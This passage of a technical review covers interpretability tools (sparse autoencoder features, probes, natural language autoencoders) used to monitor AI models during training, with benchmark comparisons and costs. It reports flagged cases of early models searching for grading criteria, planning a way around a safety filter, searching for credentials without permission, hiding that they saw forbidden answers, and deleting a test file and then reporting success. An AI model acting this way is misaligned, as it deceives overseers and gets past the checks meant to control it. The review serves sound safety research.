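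2. An automated program built pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts, and used them to find SAE features that responded to it. The researchers added features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
3. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if this was in the 99th percentile relative to a reference set.
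4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as when the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst.

The sorting in the fourth step is essential because the number of flags does not show how often the model misbehaved. If the reference set resembles the training transcripts, each feature will flag about 1% of those transcripts even when the model does nothing wrong. With 20 features that fire independently, about 18% of transcripts would pass at least one threshold. The system is also more likely to flag long transcripts because it uses each feature's maximum.

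The procedure can find problems, but it does not show how many it missed. Reviewers see a transcript through this system only if one of the chosen features activates strongly, and Anthropic gives no estimate of misses or false alarms. The company sometimes corrected faults in training that the monitoring had exposed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. This was sensible, since a model penalised for activating a feature might learn to misbehave without activating it.

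### What the flagged episodes show

Anthropic describes a few episodes "out of many more", most of them from early versions of the model. They show that the monitoring can help people find real misconduct by the model, but not how common that misconduct was. Anthropic says the final version may behave differently.

In one episode, the model searched the computer's files for clues about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired during the search. Anyone who read the commands would have found them suspicious, so the feature was useful for picking this transcript out from many others.

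In another case, the label was a worse guide. The task required the model to delete some files, but a mistake in the training set-up left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could make it more likely to ignore instructions elsewhere. That concern depends heavily on the label. The feature might respond to any departure from what someone asked for, in which case rewarding a harmless improvisation would matter much less.

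In a third episode, an automated safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model wrote that the filter was right, then wrote a plan to get the same result another way. In what looks like clear evidence of bad intent, features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations fired as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these.

The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, which Anthropic previously called an activation oracle, to describe the activation vectors. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate because the task required the setting and the user would make the final decision. Anthropic interprets the features as having represented the act of getting round a check, but not a judgement by the model that this was wrong. The filter blocked the second attempt too, and the model then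 wrote a script without the setting.

The verbalizer can invent details, so its account does not prove that the model was innocent. But the episode shows that the firing of secrecy features is not enough to conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong. The system card often describes such features as signs of "awareness" that an action is unsafe or against the rules. When one of these features fires, it shows only that the activation vector resembled those produced by texts about secrecy or rule-breaking.

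In another case, the researchers relied on features that did not fire. The model was told not to read certain records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It then submitted the answer without admitting that it had seen it, and adjusted its stated uncertainty to look less suspicious. Features for cheating fired strongly once the answer appeared, but no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the search was an accident, which is possible, but inactive features are weak evidence. The later misconduct is better established, because the model wrote about avoiding suspicion in its visible reasoning.

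### A feature that can encourage or prevent misconduct

Anthropic also tested what some of these features do. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task, so it began searching the computer for them without permission. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" activated at intervals. If that feature had been causing the search, amplifying the feature should have made the search more likely.

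When the researchers raised the feature moderately, the model searched for the credentials less because it was more likely to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. When they lowered the feature, the model also searched less, but because the option of looking for the credentials never came up and it worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misconduct more common, and a larger one led to refusal.

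Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and the fact that it is bad. A small increase in the feature may activate the model's representation of the action, while a large one triggers its tendency to refuse. To support this interpretation, the researchers compared the feature with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but the cosine similarity was only 0.13. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the resemblance is probably not due to chance, but most of the feature's direction is unrelated to these emotions.

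This result complicates the use of features as alarms, because when "unsafe and risky code" fires, the model may be about to do something dangerous or about to refuse. Permanently suppressing the feature might therefore remove a safeguard. Gradient-based attribution could also rate an important feature like this one as irrelevant. In this transcript, the search became less common when the feature was either raised or lowered, so it was most common somewhere near the feature's natural strength, and the gradient is close to zero at such a peak.

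In a related experiment, the researchers took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before that point, and had the model continue each one many times. They tested SAE features alongside directions for emotions and personality traits, which they derived from contrasting texts. Directions for calm, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely. Directions for unpleasant emotions and for traits such as caution and perfectionism made the model deliberate more and do less damage. Anthropic does not name SAE features among the groups that had reliable effects.

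### Why did the model change during training?

In the Sonnet 4.5 analysis, a feature became more active during training, and suppressing it made the model behave worse. Researchers inferred that the feature's increased activity had probably helped to improve the model's behaviour. With Mythos Preview, researchers looked for this pattern more widely and could not find it.

To measure how behaviour had changed, they first took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had both the base model and the trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had declined modestly. The base model also misbehaved in many cases, though the earlier part of each transcript may have made this more likely.

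The researchers then tried to connect these changes with features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, and how strongly a feature affected behaviour was not clearly related to how much its activation had risen or fallen. These results weaken the argument about Sonnet 4.5, which assumes that a feature does the same thing in the early version as in the final one. If later layers have changed how they respond to a feature, its influence can grow while its activation stays constant, or its activation can rise without affecting behaviour.

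The researchers sometimes succeeded with a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct. They found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Anthropic concludes that training may have reinforced at least some of these habits directly, without changing any general mechanism. OpenAI's toxic persona feature, described earlier, connected bad training data with broad misbehaviour, but that model had received only brief training on one kind of bad answer.

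### Claude Mythos 5 and the missing grader features

SAEs have a much smaller role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June. Anthropic instead monitored the model with probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested, which it ran on every transcript for most of post-training. An AI investigator then examined the worrying transcripts, mainly by using a natural language autoencoder to translate activation vectors into words.

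This combination found cases similar to those from the SAE monitoring. In one, the model described a missing image in detail, and the translated vectors repeatedly referred to its answer as fabricated. In another, it abandoned a thorough search after one attempt. The translations mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Probe labels can also mislead. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a case of reward hacking.

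Anthropic warns that the translations can contain invented details, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The same caution applies to SAE features. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes an analysis of the model's internals.

In these documents, SAEs fail most clearly at detecting awareness of graders. A model that thinks about its grader during reinforcement learning may learn to impress it instead of doing good work. A warning sign had appeared in Mythos Preview, which once deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired, and the activation verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for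 graders. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small. However, the instructions had mentioned a reward, so some thought of grading would be unsurprising, and nobody tested whether it influenced the deletion.

For Mythos 5, the researchers tried to measure unspoken awareness of a grader systematically in coding tasks, using a version of the model that differed from the final one. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, translated the activation vectors into words, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions and their context showed this awareness. It was more common in tasks that the company had already classed as vulnerable to exploitation of the grader, and it increased during training. Most cases showed only awareness that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was adapting its work to please one.

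The researchers checked these results using directions derived from contrasting prompts, such as one in which an assistant is writing code and another in which the code will be graded. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Suppressing such directions also made the model less likely to draw attention to its own good conduct, say that it had followed instructions, or present minor decisions as difficult judgements, and it lowered the model's reward for behaviour. The effects were mostly on presentation, but they show that these directions can influence what the model writes.

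The researchers also tried to use SAEs to measure the model's awareness of graders, but could not. Anthropic says the SAEs may lack suitable features, or its method of interpreting features may have missed them. Either could happen because "being aware of a grader" combines several simpler ideas, such as an observer, a score and the model's own work. An SAE might represent each idea separately, in which case none of the labels would mention a grader. Anthropic suggests using more relevant texts, either to train the SAEs or to interpret their features.

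The success of the contrasting prompts suggests that the activation vectors contained at least some of the information. One could choose between the explanations by training a classifier on the SAE's feature activations, using transcripts from the same kinds of task with and without signs of awareness. If it worked as well as a probe on the original vectors, the SAE would have kept the information and the problem would be the labels. If it did much worse, the SAE would have lost the information.

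## When do features beat simpler tools?

In tests on more than a hundred concepts, probes trained on the original activation vectors usually did better than probes trained on SAE features. SAE features contain no extra information, but researchers tested them because meaningful features might keep a probe from relying on accidental patterns in its training data.

### Detecting a known concept

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests with SAE features. They expected features to do best on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn quirks of its training set.

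The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, and some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They also included new harmless tasks applied to harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals.

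An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, though the researchers had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed vectors to check whether the SAE had lost information. It scored 0.002 below the original probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 below it on new ones, so the reconstruction error contained some of the useful information. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or that the SAE may represent accidental clues just as clearly as genuine ones. The test covers only one concept, and a probe that scores 0.999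 leaves little room for another method to do better.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results on test data when they picked whichever method did best on validation data.

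With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped the labels of up to half the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

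On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations of them, where it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for features on a single dataset, using each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues first used only the last token. When they used the maximum instead, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But that share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

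Better SAEs might change this, but there is little clear progress so far. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, probes built on newer ones performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that reconstruction loss, which most new designs aim to reduce, may be a poor measure of how useful an SAE is.

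### Changing what a model writes

Training a probe requires labelled examples. Someone who has only the name of a concept could instead search the feature labels for it and use a feature the search returns. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for detection and steering.

AxBench sampled 500 feature labels for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2, and used GPT-4o-mini to write texts that expressed each concept. Methods that need training received 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

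| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
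| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have given features an advantage. Choosing the feature by its performance on the examples instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels explain most of the deficit, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was about names of researchers. The high score for word counts suggests that the detection test was fairly easy, since vocabulary alone was enough to get most of the answers right.

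Better labels would not obviously help with steering. The feature that was best at detecting a concept was no better at steering than the one with the matching label, and the linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. This fits the earlier finding that features that track the input often differ from those that change the output.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for features that fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They discarded features with a low output score, the measure from Arad and colleagues described earlier, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

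On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement depended on the new selection and labelling. Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

AxBench measures how well an SAE can steer towards a concept from a long list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen show how well the best few features steer towards closely matching topics. Their topics were also simpler, and prompting did better on them too. Selecting those features requires thousands of tagged posts, which a researcher could instead use to fine-tune the model or calculate a direction without an SAE.

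Steering with some features also fails at any reasonable strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that barely changed the model's output. Of the remaining features, 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to reach the target effect at the strongest setting, compared with 46% at layer 36.

Prompting has an advantage here because chat models are trained to follow instructions, and it is a sensible choice for anyone who only wants different answers. It also did better than ablating race features on most of the clinical questions described earlier. But researchers who want to explain an answer still use steering, because prompting doesn't test whether a particular feature affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

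Features have had some successes with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment with little labelled data in which ablating SAE features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming). Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived.

### Describing a vector in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no list of concepts and no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models from two copies of the model under study:

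1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, h, in place of a token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning gives the verbalizer a higher reward the smaller the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is. The reconstructor trains on the same error.

This works on the same principle as an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text in place of the list of active features. Before reinforcement learning, both copies train on passages for which Claude Opus 4.5 has written a guess at what a language model would be thinking about. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. After training on the guesses alone, the two copies together explained 30–40% of the variance in the vectors, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

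The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer could have developed a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

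Invented details are a more serious problem. When the model read a passage about Korean history, the NLA's description contained the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. A reader can check claims about the passage against its text, but not claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming conclusions by other methods.

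One example is the language-switching case in Claude Opus 4.6, where the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker recurred in the descriptions well before the model replied in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them. A feature for Russia had also fired early, but the repeated wording of the descriptions suggested what to look for in the data.

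### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, using an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Unlike in the original game, the researchers trained the SAE, and the NLA, on general text that did not include the invented documents about those errors.

Without access to the audited model's training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that connected these habits to reward models.

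This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something that an SAE misses, although the comparison has several limits. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented documents, an advantage an SAE doesn't have. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. NLAs trained on a later layer described the habits but not their common cause. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. It did raise their success rate when they also had the data from later training, which they mostly searched instead.

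At least 85% of runs with an NLA but no training data failed. In the test described earlier on faults nobody had planted, NLAs improved Claude's predictions no more than SAE features did.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Goodfire, which trained the Llama SAE used in AuditBench, disputed that view in two 2026 publications.

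In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

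He also did a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative extremes of each neuron separately. About 90% of these extremes had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier studies found neurons far less interpretable. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

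Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise as neurons start to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. SAE features have the same problem with weak activations.

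Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through the model. Its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.
- They traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
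- AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The descriptions were good enough for a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

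If these results hold up, neurons have clear advantages for debugging. They have no reconstruction error, need no training, and are the same for everyone who studies the model. But the evidence does not yet show that neurons are better than features. As with feature labels, random text is an easy comparison. The list of remaining activations can also be long. In a layer with 5,000 neurons, 7.8% is 390 neurons, while *Qwen-Scope* keeps 50 or 100 features.

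A neuron shows part of what one MLP adds to a token's vector, while an SAE on the residual stream is meant to describe everything the vector contains at that point, including what attention has brought from other tokens. Someone using neurons to study what a model represents about a user may therefore need to combine them from many layers.

Direct comparisons between SAE features and neurons have had mixed results. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues, which found that SAE features were more specific to one concept than neurons were. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographical facts. Researchers are still developing SAEs. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, members of its Fellows Program call SAEs "a valuable tool" and present a new kind that averages over a turn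 of conversation.

### What each method costs

Training a full set of SAEs is expensive. Google reported that training Gemma Scope's SAEs took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and required saving about 22 million gigabytes of activation vectors. The computation alone would cost about $260,000 if each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and cost $1.50 per hour. Most researchers avoid this expense by using published SAEs, but anyone with a new model must pay for training or adapt an existing set.

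The SAEs are also large. For Qwen3-8B, an SAE with 65,536 features has 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 weights, or about 537 million. A set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model. Labelling all 2.4 million features in the set would cost only about $470 at the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated.

The cost of reading a response differs much more between methods. These are rough figures for one token in Qwen3-8B, compared with the model's own work on that token:

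| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | less than a millionth |
| SAE encoder at one layer | about 3% |
| SAE encoders at all 36 layers | about 120% |
| NLA, writing 500 tokens with a model of the same size | about 500 times |

SAEs can also save storage. A list of 50 active features takes about 200 bytes per token, with two bytes for each feature's number and two for its strength. The original vector takes about 8,000 bytes at the same precision.

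Supervised methods are hard to beat on price when the concept is already known. AxBench's training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. But these methods need a list of concepts to start from, and AxBench took its list from SAE labels.

NLAs need the most compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that using an NLA to read every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and that NLAs cannot monitor every token in a training run, though SAEs and probes might be able to. Anthropic later used probes on every transcript and an NLA on the worrying ones, which fits these limits.

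### When nobody knows what to look for

Smith and colleagues found SAEs most useful for exposing a flaw in their data while preparing their harmful-intent experiment. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to fire on question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe's excellent results depended partly on the SAE's help in cleaning the data.

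Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical sentences fired on many sentences labelled as grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority vote disagreed with the labels on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did.

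Both discoveries were possible without an SAE. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation, and they could have drawn the same conclusion from that. The ordinary probe for grammar also picked out mislabelled sentences. But a probe combines all its clues into a single direction, while an SAE lists many clues separately, often with labels that someone can read immediately. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone.

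These cases support Peng and colleagues' distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. The cases also had two groups of texts to compare, which the AuditBench investigator lacked, and an easy way to check each lead.

Researchers can also use features to trace how a model reached an answer, which they cannot do with an NLA because it describes one vector at a time. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492, the NLA's description suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and the graph of SAE features described earlier supported this explanation.
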